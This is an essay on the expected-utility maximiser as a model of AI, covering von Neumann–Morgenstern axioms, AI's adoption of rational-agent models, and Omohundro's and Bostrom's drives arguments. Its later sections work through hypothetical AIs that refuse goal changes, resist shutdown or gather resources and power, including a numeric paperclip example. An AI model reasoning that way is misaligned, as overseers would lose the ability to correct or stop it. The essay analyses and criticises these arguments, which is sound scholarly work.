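# The expected-utility maximiser as a model of AI: its origins, its critics and its fit to real systems

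## What it means to call an AI an expected-utility maximiser

In decision theory, an expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the best average result. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility, that measures how good it is, and likelier outcomes count for more in the average. Economists have modelled people this way since the 1940s. Many researchers apply the same model to advanced AI and have drawn some alarming conclusions from it. The most famous is that a machine built to make paperclips would use the whole planet as raw material. Some critics reply that the model describes something other than intelligence. They variously see it as the selfish chooser of economics textbooks, the capitalist firm or the utilitarian moralist. Others accept the mathematics but doubt that it fits the neural networks that companies train. The two sides often mean different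 things by "utility", which makes it hard to see where they disagree.

### Preferences, lotteries and numbers

Decision theory starts from preferences. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) gives the definition common in economics books: to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A when both are on offer. He adds that it needs some repair, because a person who finds two options equally good still picks one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers would rather think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. The behavioural definition is easier to apply to machines, because it doesn't require them to make judgements or have feelings.

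A lottery, in this vocabulary, is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. Driving to work is a lottery over arriving on time, arriving late and crashing. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) · u(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, p(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome.

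In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, then work out Bangkok's utility by finding which gamble between the two she would accept in its place. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. She would therefore choose Bangkok over a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If the chance of Cardiff were 80%, she would choose the lottery.

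The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4 and the 60% gamble to 3.4, so the choice stays the same. The relative spacing of the utilities does matter, so a ranking of outcomes alone cannot guide choices under risk. If Bangkok were at 0.5 on the original scale, the three cities would rank in the same order, but the 60% gamble would win.

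Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same arithmetic to a robot police officer that sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes, none of which includes what happens to the robot. Hibbard assigns a utility of 1 if neither is harmed, 0.8 if only the hitman dies, 0.2 if only the victim dies, 0 if both die, and intermediate values to the rest. With the probabilities he assumes, shooting has an expected utility of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots.

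### The four axioms and what they prove

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for any agent to choose by averages. Their argument starts from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences among lotteries, rather than from numbers.

Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Whether rationality requires this is disputed, and AI researchers have debated it especially since 2018. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.

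Continuity requires that, given a bad, a middling and a good option, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as the middling one. No outcome can therefore be so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. People tend to balk at this when the gamble is between death and $10, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. An agent with an absolute prohibition on killing an innocent person, which would accept no chance of doing so for any gain, violates the axiom.

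Independence requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A still does so when the same third option is mixed into both with the same probability. Many people violate this condition, though it sounds reasonable. The French economist Allais described the best-known case in the early 1950s. One of 100 tickets is drawn at random. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn; the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. The 66 tickets are then changed to pay nothing under either option. This leaves 34 chances in 100 of $2,400 against 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, and many people now choose the second option. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 · u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 · u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse.

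Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected values rank the lotteries as the agent does. They also proved that the function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists call such a result a representation theorem. The construction generalises the holiday example by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, every outcome in between matches some lottery between the worst and the best, and the chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, one may replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery. The ordinary laws of probability then reduce the complicated lottery to a single chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the agent prefers the larger chance. (The textbook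 *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this reduction as a fifth axiom.) Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Ten years later, the statistician Leonard Savage used a longer list of axioms to derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well.

The axioms still need a defence, and the usual one for transitivity is the money pump. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* borrows an example from Broome about a traveller called Maurice. He prefers Rome to the mountains because mountains frighten him, and the mountains to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. But he prefers home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, so his preferences form a cycle. If he holds a ticket to Rome, he will pay a dollar to swap it for staying at home, another to swap home for the mountains, and a third to swap the mountains for Rome. He agrees to every trade and ends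 up with his original ticket and three dollars less. The argument assumes that an agent will always trade on its preferences, one offer at a time, without considering where the series of trades leads.

### A description of choices or a calculation inside

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an observer can describe an agent that obeys the axioms as maximising expected utility, but not that the agent contains a utility function, consults it or calculates any averages. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, draw a comparison with a cash machine, which anyone can describe as an unusually hard-working human teller although it is still a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until his beliefs and desires are replaced by Moriarty's, while his preferences among options stay the same. The theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities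 for him as before, although these no longer match his actual beliefs and desires.

Writers on AI do not always separate description from mechanism. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), correctly states the theorem as a result about how preferences "must be representable". He then adds that "rational decision making is best-average-case decision making", which a reader could easily take as a claim about how a rational agent decides.

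Some machines do calculate expected utility. Hibbard uses equations to define an ideal agent that predicts the observations that could follow each action, scores the resulting histories, and takes the action with the highest expected score. An engineer could read such a machine's utility function and work out what it would do in a new situation. If a system has only chosen consistently so far, an observer can fit a utility function to its past choices, but its next choice may not fit that function.

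Such a function can also be too easy to fit. If "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains" count as two different outcomes, Maurice's preferences are no longer circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that if outcomes can include any detail, every pattern of choice maximises some utility function and the theory rules nothing out. Calling an AI an expected-utility maximiser is informative only once somebody has fixed what counts as an outcome, preferably before looking at what the AI chose.

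### Utility, selfishness, profit and utilitarianism

The word "utility" is older than the theorem. Jeremy Bentham, the first clear exponent of utilitarianism, used it for whatever in a thing tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" (Broome, *Utility*, 1991). Economists now define it as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that they also use it to mean a person's wellbeing and draw false conclusions from the double meaning. People can prefer what is bad for them. Broome, for example, prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to brushing them quickly, but his dentist has hinted that thorough brushing wears teeth out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers the option that is worse for him.

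Homo economicus, the idealised chooser of economic theory, is usually both consistent and self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the common misconception that a utility function must ignore ethical considerations to the selfish agents in economic models. But the term can also mean a perfectly rational agent, leaving open whose interests it serves. The computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman, quoted in Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), use it this way when they write that AI researchers want to build a "synthetic homo economicus".

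A profit-seeking firm has one particular utility function, in which the value of an outcome is money. Hibbard imagines a company whose chief executive tells its AI to maximise profits, and he writes this goal as a sum of yearly profits in which later years count for less. He treats it as one of many ways to assign values, and proposes others that count human welfare. Even an agent that cares only about money need not rank gambles by their average payout, as Daniel Bernoulli recognised in 1738. It may prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing if the second $100 adds less utility than the first.

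Utilitarianism is a moral theory on which the right act produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's equally. To derive it from the theorem, one would have to show that the utilities measure how well off people are, and then find a common unit in which to add them up. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote, in a passage that Broome quotes, that the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale "has nothing to do with welfare considerations", since it reflects people's tastes for gambling. John Harsanyi, another economist, held that the scale shows how much people's goals matter to them and so belongs in ethics. Broome thinks that Harsanyi relied here on the mere word "utility", though he grants that Harsanyi's other work contains a much better argument. The theorem also provides no common unit, because it gives each person a separate scale and no way to convert between them. Two travellers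 may agree about every gamble among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it merely the least bad of the three.

Hibbard conflates these senses. His argument for "utilitarian ethics for AI" is that numbers can express any complete and transitive ethical preferences. But numbers can also express many rule-based ethics, as he points out, so the argument does not favour any particular moral theory.

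A perfect altruist can be an expected-utility maximiser. A woman might care only about how many of her neighbours have heating this winter. She can give her savings to a charity that will certainly heat 40 homes, or to one with an even chance of heating 100 homes or none. If her utility is the number of heated homes, the expected utilities are 40 and 50, and she chooses the gamble. If her utility is the square root of that number, they are about 6.3 and 5, and she chooses the certain 40. Either way she gives away her savings and satisfies all four axioms. In the second case she does not maximise the expected total of the good she does, whereas a utilitarian who measured welfare in heated homes would.

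### Origin, content and fit

Complaints against the model concern three different questions: where AI researchers got it, what it assumes about values, and whether real AI systems behave as it predicts. Books, citations and recollections can settle the first. Definitions and proofs are relevant to the second, and the third requires observing the systems.

Economists developed the model with human choosers in mind, but it fits humans badly. Meacham and Weisberg cite a long series of experiments, along with everyday cases such as the shopper who will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Since the model can fail to fit the people it was developed for, its origin is hardly a reason to think it false of machines. Naudé suggests that AI systems may resemble homo economicus more closely than humans do, while noting that machines also work with limited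 information and computing power.

The content of a system's preferences is likewise a separate question from whether the system fits the model. The axioms permit an altruist, but a company may still train a system to pursue profit and get the greedy maximiser that critics describe. The greed would come from the company's choice of goal. Training may also produce a system with no stable preferences, which would not be a maximiser even if the axioms are as neutral about values as their defenders say.

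## 1944 to 2015: how AI took its rational agent from game theory and economics

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out their axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book written mainly for economists about choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Savage published his version in 1954, two years before AI got its name. For about thirty years, most AI researchers had a different idea of a rational machine, and they didn't take up expected utility seriously until the 1980s.

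### Strategists, engineers and small worlds

The American military paid for much of the theory's early growth. *A Tale of Two Rationalities* (Foka-Kavalieraki, 2025) traces its spread from Princeton in the 1940s to Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the RAND Corporation, a California think tank where strategists planned for nuclear war. Economists there worked with psychologists, mathematicians and political scientists on deterrence, arms races and voting. By 1953 RAND had issued a bibliography of its staff's work on games.

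Engineers were developing similar mathematics for problems that involved neither an opponent nor a market. Operations research grew out of British efforts to make the best use of radar during the Second World War. In 1957 the mathematician Richard Bellman gave it a formal model of sequential choices, the Markov decision process. In this model, each action brings a payoff and changes the state of the world with certain probabilities, and the task is to find the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total payoff. Control engineers, who design self-regulating devices such as thermostats, looked for the controller that would maximise some objective over time. Russell and Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence* (second edition, 2003), say this roughly matches their own view of AI. They think the two fields separated because they used different tools. Control theorists used calculus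 and matrix algebra, which suit systems with a fixed set of continuous variables, while the founders of AI turned to logic because they wanted to work on language, vision and planning.

Savage meant his extension only for "small worlds", problems in which the agent can list in advance every state of affairs that bears on the choice. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI agents designed on this theory stay confined to such narrow domains and so pose little threat to humanity. That follows only if the designers keep the agent inside the world they have listed, because an agent that applied the same calculation outside it would choose badly but could still do damage.

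### Proofs and good-enough answers

In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, proposed that a rational agent should take any action it believes is certain to achieve one of its goals. This definition involved no averaging over possible outcomes. Allen Newell, another founder, restated the principle in the early 1980s. Russell and Subramanian wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that if AI had a theoretical foundation at all, it was this principle. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who described reasoning from a need to an action: I need a covering, a cloak is a covering, so I have to make a cloak. Newell and Herbert Simon programmed a version of Aristotle's method in their General Problem Solver, which worked backwards from a goal to the steps that would reach it.

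An agent of this kind searches for a proof that an action will achieve its goal. Suppose a delivery robot has to get a parcel to a customer by noon. The motorway gets it there in time on 95% of days and costs £10 in tolls, while the back road is free and works on 80% of days. Neither road is certain to succeed, so neither choice is rational under the logical definition. If both roads were certain to work, the robot could rationally take either one, whatever the toll.

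An expected-utility maximiser can choose in either case, provided somebody has specified what a punctual delivery is worth. If it is worth £50 and utility equals money, the motorway scores 0.95 × 50 − 10 = 37.5 and the back road scores 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the robot takes the back road. At £100 the scores are 85 and 80, so it takes the motorway and pays the toll.

Simon offered a third possibility. He argued that real decision-makers have limited time and powers of thought, so they "satisfice". They look through the options until one meets a preset standard, the aspiration level, and then stop. A robot that needs at least a 75% chance of arriving in time, and considers the back road first, takes it without examining the motorway. It never has to compare all the options or assign a value to punctuality. Simon won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for early work showing that such models describe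 human behaviour better than models of optimal choice do.

Satisficing was incomplete as a method for building machines, because somebody has to set the aspiration level. A machine's owner will probably want the level that gives the best results after allowing for search time, and finding that level is again an optimisation problem. Simon himself wrote in 1976 that the overall problem was to find the best decision "net of computational costs". Russell and Subramanian observe that researchers calculated optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but that Simon's work produced no general framework for designing agents.

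### Expected utility arrives in AI

Russell and Norvig write that for many years AI developed "along entirely separate paths" from economics and operations research, partly because rational decisions seemed too complex to compute. By the late 1980s, computing them seemed more feasible. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion wrote in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988) that interest in decision theory had revived because researchers had analysed the limitations of AI's traditional reasoning techniques and had found more expressive ways to represent decision problems that were also easier to compute with. One was the influence diagram, a graph of the choices, uncertain facts and values in a decision, from which a program can calculate the best choice.

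In *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (1995), Wellman added a conceptual argument, objecting that Newell's principle relied on makeshift additional rules to handle degrees of preference and to divide limited resources among activities. Doing one thing means giving up others, so a program needs some measure of how much each is worth. Wellman did keep Newell's idea that people make sense of a machine by attributing knowledge and goals to it. They can do so only if the knowledge and goals fit with the machine's actions. He calls this fit "coherence", using the word more broadly than decision theorists, for whom it means that preferences obey the axioms.

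In 1995 Russell and Norvig published the first edition of their textbook, which became the standard one in the field. They organised it around an agent that takes whatever action it expects to do best by a given measure of performance. The second edition explains why they preferred this agent to a machine that reasons correctly or one that imitates people. Correct inference is only one way of acting well, since someone who touches a hot stove does better to recoil than to deliberate. Human behaviour evolved in one environment and is far from perfect, whereas the standard of rationality is general and clearly defined. Neither reason depends on a view about markets or self-interest. Wellman took the book's many references to rationality and resource allocation as a sign of how far economic ideas had spread in AI, but Russell and Norvig did not add economics and game theory to their account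 of the field's historical sources until the second edition.

### The best program a machine can run

The new standard was impractical because working out the best action takes time, and the world changes meanwhile. Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises expected utility at every instant, and they point out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end, without accounting for the clock, would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1971 that an agent should include the utility it loses by deliberating when it calculates expected utility. But deciding how long to think also takes time, and that decision is often harder than the original one.

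Russell and Subramanian proposed to rank programs instead of actions. Write V(l, M, **E**) for the expected utility of what happens when program *l* runs on machine *M* in a range of possible environments **E**. A bounded-optimal agent is one that runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), with *l* in L_M

where L_M is the set of all programs that the machine can run. In other words, no other program would do better on that machine. Because the set is finite, at least one program always meets the standard, which is more than one can say of perfect rationality.

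Their illustration is a mail-sorting machine that has to read the address on a letter and send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. In a worked example, they give an agent three decision procedures, which we can think of as address readers. Each has a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its answer. The first takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and when it comes, the machine acts on the best answer so far.

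If the machine runs all three in that order, it has only the fast reader's answer from 2 seconds to 7 seconds, and the middling reader's answer after that. The slow reader never finishes. The value of this program is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. A program that runs only the slow reader is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and one that runs only the middling reader is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the most accurate reader makes a worse program than a less accurate one. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is fixed, the best program consists of the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. With a deadline of 6 seconds, that is the middling reader.

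The utility function in this theory belongs to the designer. Russell and Subramanian place it outside the agent and say the agent need not contain any representation of it. A sorter that runs only the middling reader never compares expected utilities, because its designer has already done so. Bounded optimality therefore judges a machine by expected utility without requiring the machine to calculate it.

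Bounded optimality did not replace perfect rationality as the ideal. Russell and Subramanian had constructed their optimal agents only for a simple class of machines, and they wrote that their larger proposal, to treat AI as the study of bounded optimality, "may, or may not, stand the test of time". In 2003 Russell and Norvig adopted perfect rationality as the working hypothesis for most of their book because it simplifies the analysis, but they warned that no machine could achieve it in complicated environments. Researchers had come to prefer expected utility to the logical definition because it could handle uncertainty and trade-offs. Its advantage over satisficing and bounded optimality was that they could state it in a line and apply it to any problem, at least in theory.

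In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) saw the field of AI as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they called *machina economicus*. They suggested that economists' theories about designing rules and incentives might prove more relevant to machines than to people, since machines may come closer to meeting the theories' idealised assumptions.

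In an interview for Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, Parkes noted that researchers had effectively solved a restricted two-player form of poker after decades of work, but he thought perfect rationality would almost surely remain out of reach in many complex settings. His rational machines also did not have to be selfish. One would ask a client to compare pairs of houses until it had learned enough about her preferences to find her a home. Another, a car told to reach the city as fast as possible, might run red lights after weighing the chance of getting caught. Both machines pursue goals that a person gave them, and the car behaves badly because it was told only to be fast.

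### Cold War strategy, Chicago economics and markets

O'Sullivan gives a more critical history in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He calls RAND the "conceptual nursery" for the idea of intelligence as pure calculation, divorced from culture and politics. He says the pioneers of AI inherited this idea and that it then passed to a circle of futurists around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who built utility functions and the paperclip maximiser into a theory of machines that did not yet exist. O'Sullivan grants that the futurists clarified some questions about control and long-term risk.

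Von Neumann links game theory to early speculation about machines that improve themselves, as O'Sullivan says, but other steps in O'Sullivan's account are weak. O'Sullivan names Alan Turing as an heir of the RAND framework without explaining how Turing, who worked in England, came by it. Turing's test is whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and it involves no maximising. Simon most clearly belonged to both economics and AI, but he brought logical problem-solving and satisficing to AI. O'Sullivan also leaves out the computer scientists of the 1980s and 1990s who adopted utility functions because logic could not deal with uncertainty.

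Foka-Kavalieraki reviews the work of historians who have studied the military connection more closely. S. M. Amadae argues that RAND developed rational choice theory as a science of military decisions, and that the theory's advocates then carried it into domestic government. Amadae also argues that it served as a philosophical defence of capitalist democracy against collectivism. Paul Erickson and five co-authors describe an attempt to replace human judgement with "a finite, well-defined set of rules". Philip Mirowski calls the strategists who blended people and machines in their analyses "cyborgs".

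These histories help explain why the theory attracted so much money and prestige after the war, but they explain less about its content, much of which predates the Cold War. Bernoulli averaged utilities in 1738, the philosopher Frank Ramsey's formal treatment appeared in 1931, and von Neumann and Morgenstern signed the preface to their book in January 1943.

Foka-Kavalieraki accepts Amadae's view that the axiomatic theory was a science of control. She uses it to separate the theory from the Chicago school of Milton Friedman and Gary Becker, whom critics usually have in mind when they connect rational choice with free markets. Friedman judged theories by their predictions and complained that the mathematical economists built "formal models of imaginary worlds". The two groups also differed in politics. Friedman's biographer Lanny Ebenstein places opinion at the Cowles Commission, a group of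 mathematical economists based at the University of Chicago from 1939 to 1955, somewhere between Keynes and the socialist economist Oskar Lange, with a number of members closer to Lange. Members tended to see optimisation as a way to manage an economy. In a 1963 report for RAND, the Chicago economist Ronald Coase proposed that the government auction radio frequencies. RAND suppressed the report, which remained unpublished for about three decades.

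Foka-Kavalieraki overstates the separation between the two traditions when she writes that they had no connection. By her own account Friedman often attended Cowles seminars, and he published work with Savage on the utility analysis of risk. The sympathies of the Cowles economists show that people who favoured planning found the mathematics appealing, but not that any socialist government planned by maximising expected utility. Still, those sympathies are hard to reconcile with the idea that the theory was free-market doctrine in disguise. Even the Chicago version did not require greed, since Becker allowed for preferences that were "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic".

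Calling the model's origin "market-style" is partly accurate. Léon Walras, whom Russell and Norvig credit with the first mathematical treatment of utility, was a theorist of market exchange. AI researchers also borrowed directly from markets. In 1993 Wellman began designing distributed computer systems as competitive economies, and he later argued that software agents from different makers would often have to trade because the market is society's default way of dealing with others. But he treated markets as a decentralised way to coordinate many agents, and argued separately that each agent should be rational. The delivery robot choosing between two roads has nobody to trade with. The model's method can fairly be called "economic" if the word covers wartime planners and game theorists as well as defenders of the market.

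## From 2007: the argument that a rational machine will seek resources and power

Russell and Norvig treated expected utility as a standard by which engineers could judge the machines they built. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro instead predicted that machines able to rewrite their own software would become expected-utility maximisers, whatever their original design. He thought that even a chess-playing maximiser would resist anybody who tried to switch it off. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) credits the model to von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

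### Why a self-improving machine would adopt a utility function

The argument starts with a system that pursues a goal by choosing the actions most likely to achieve it. Omohundro explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, that the argument applies whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

Such a system can change itself as well as the world. A chess program that makes its own search more efficient will play better in every later game, so the change is worth a lot by the program's own measure. But if the new code pursues a slightly different goal, the program may work against its old goal for the rest of its existence. It therefore has reason to study its own workings before changing them, and to record its goals exactly so that later versions can make further changes that serve those goals. If it has several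 goals, the record must include how much each one counts. For example, a robot that plays both chess and checkers must specify how many games of one are worth a game of the other. Once it has weighted every outcome in this way, it has a utility function.

Von Neumann and Savage had derived expected utility from axioms, but Omohundro conceded in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) that a machine with a complicated history need not obey them. He asked what it would lose by breaking them. He called a flaw a "vulnerability" if it makes the system use up resources with no benefit by the system's own values. The basic resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Circular preferences like Maurice's are one example of a vulnerability. Another is willingness to accept "Dutch bets", which together lose the agent money whatever the outcome. Omohundro's theorem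 is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

Animals keep many such flaws. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in the family car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Natural selection would remove that habit only where shiny bumpers were common. A self-improving machine could search for weaknesses before anything exposed them, and it would have reason to fix any that took few enough resources to repair.

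The theorem concerns only behaviour. Omohundro's claim that the machine would contain an explicit utility function depends on the earlier argument about recording goals for later versions, so it applies only to machines that rewrite themselves. More importantly, although he explains how a machine might make muddled goals consistent, he assumes that it has goals and plans ahead to reach them.

### Survival, resources and a change of goal

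Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His 2007 talk lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Efficiency means moving each resource where it adds most to expected utility, until an extra unit would add the same amount everywhere. He hoped that creativity, the search for new ways to produce utility, might lead machines to music and poetry.

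The alarming drives are self-preservation and acquisition. A robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins would give a very low score to a future in which somebody unplugs it, because it would win no more games. Extra computers and energy would help it win more, and most of the universe's energy and matter is far from Earth. "You're building a chess machine," Omohundro told his audience, "and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." Nobody has to program these aims, because they follow from the chess goal and some knowledge of the world.

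The argument that a machine will protect its goals works the same way. Suppose a factory AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes this year, and it expects to make 1,000,000. Its engineers decide to change its goal to staples. If it accepts, it will make 50,000 paperclips before the change takes effect and none afterwards. If it refuses, there is an 80% chance that the engineers give up and a 20% chance that they scrap the AI at once.

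EU(accept) = 50,000

EU(refuse) = 0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800,000

The AI refuses, and would refuse whenever it had more than a 5% chance of succeeding. It gives no value to the staples it could make, because it compares the two futures using its current utility function.

The machine would give in if the numbers were different. If the engineers offer to let it divide its time equally between the products, and refusing has only a 40% chance of success, then accepting is worth 500,000 paperclips and refusing is worth 400,000. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), posted on Omohundro's website, describes similar bargains, in which a defeated military system accepts new goals that keep part of the old ones and an impoverished system takes payment to promote a marketer's products. Omohundro also said in his 2008 talk that a system might give itself a desire for revenge to deter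 attackers, even when revenge would leave it worse off.

The refusal also depends on what the AI values. Suppose its utility is the number of items it makes that the engineers want at the time. Once they have switched to staples, more paperclips are worth nothing to it and 900,000 staples are worth 900,000, so it accepts. It is still an expected-utility maximiser. (It might also try to persuade the engineers to want whatever is easiest to make, so this goal has problems of its own.)

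*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the idea that rational agents protect their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its goals, because by then the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. A commenter on the paper replied that this was a dispute about words, and that the agents to fear care about some outcome as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, whether or not we call that a goal. The paperclip example supports the commenter, because the AI's present utility function covers the whole year's paperclips, including those it would no longer make after the change. The objection works better against an agent that cares only about achieving whatever goal it has at the time.

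### Who says machines will behave like *homo economicus*?

Omohundro expected *homo economicus* to describe AIs much better than it describes people. In an early online exchange about his paper, a sceptic objected that nobody had shown this. Humans do not behave like *homo economicus*, and the sceptic saw no reason why a sentient machine should. To the sceptic, the paper seemed to assume what it set out to prove. A defender replied that an AI that departed from the model would use up its resources without attaining its goals. The defender added that humans have many such weaknesses and are generally worse off for them.

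This reply gives a machine that can see its own weaknesses a reason to remove them. It doesn't show how far the machine will get. Finding and repairing an inconsistency also uses resources, and Omohundro himself said that a system would do it only if the price was not too high. Many people choose inconsistently in Allais's lottery problem and lose little by it, because nobody follows them around offering the trades that would exploit it. (Whether other agents would in practice find and correct such flaws became a separate dispute after 2018.)

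Even where the reply succeeds, it doesn't settle what the machine values. Omohundro described rational systems as devices for converting resources into expected utility, and said that an altruistic one would spend its resources on world peace. He also compared acquisitive AIs to profit-maximising corporations, years before critics began to interpret the paperclip story as being about capitalism. The altruistic system and the corporation have the same reason to gather resources. The rest of a system's utility function determines what it is willing to do to get them and how it uses them.

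The sceptic also argued that some utility functions would not produce the drives. The defender agreed, and suggested an AI with a clause in its utility function that made it turn itself off in 2100. An off-switch for humans to use is harder to design. If an AI expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 8 if somebody shuts it down, it has reason to stop people from using the switch. If we raise the value of shutdown to 12, it has reason to press the switch itself. It has no reason to interfere only when the two values are exactly equal, and any new information could make them unequal.

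### Bostrom's two theses and the paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided it into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples of such means are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

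Bostrom had described the paperclip maximiser in 2003. It is a factory's AI whose single final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it is intelligent enough, it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. It is not hostile to people, but they contain useful atoms and might try to stop it. Orthogonality allows a highly intelligent system to have such a trivial goal, and instrumental convergence makes the goal dangerous. Bostrom concluded that the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence was existential catastrophe.

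Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it does not imply that a company training an AI to run a factory will get one that cares only about paperclips. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, points out that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the other desires it could have had. He also asks why it must want anything, since people only loosely describe most technology as having desires. He then grants Bostrom both points for the sake of argument.

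Recent defenders rely on more than convergence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, makes three separate claims: that superintelligent AI will very likely behave in a goal-oriented way, that it will very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal. Bostrom's theses bear mainly on the third.

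Bostrom argued that giving an AI a limited goal might not stop it from seeking resources. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had done so, and might keep building better equipment to count them. This argument holds only if the AI loses nothing it cares about by building the equipment. Suppose success is worth 1 and another round of counting would raise the probability of success by 0.0001. If the designers give the AI a utility function that deducts 0.001 for the materials, it will stop, and it will be just as rational as an AI that keeps counting.

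### Useful to have, worth pursuing, worth a catastrophe

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Gallow objects that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. It would be irrational for an AI that wants only to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible to stop and acquire advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

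Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that it would do so even when we wouldn't bother. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. His answer is only partly convincing. Greater ability reduces the time and the risk of failure involved in getting most things, and those matter for many goals. But it doesn't make harming people any less of a drawback to an agent that cares about them.

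Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that an AI might pursue power without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He likes to be paid every month but does not want to rule the world. To show that disaster is likely, one would have to argue that AIs will want power so much, and care so little about what they would destroy to get it, that they would permanently disempower humanity.

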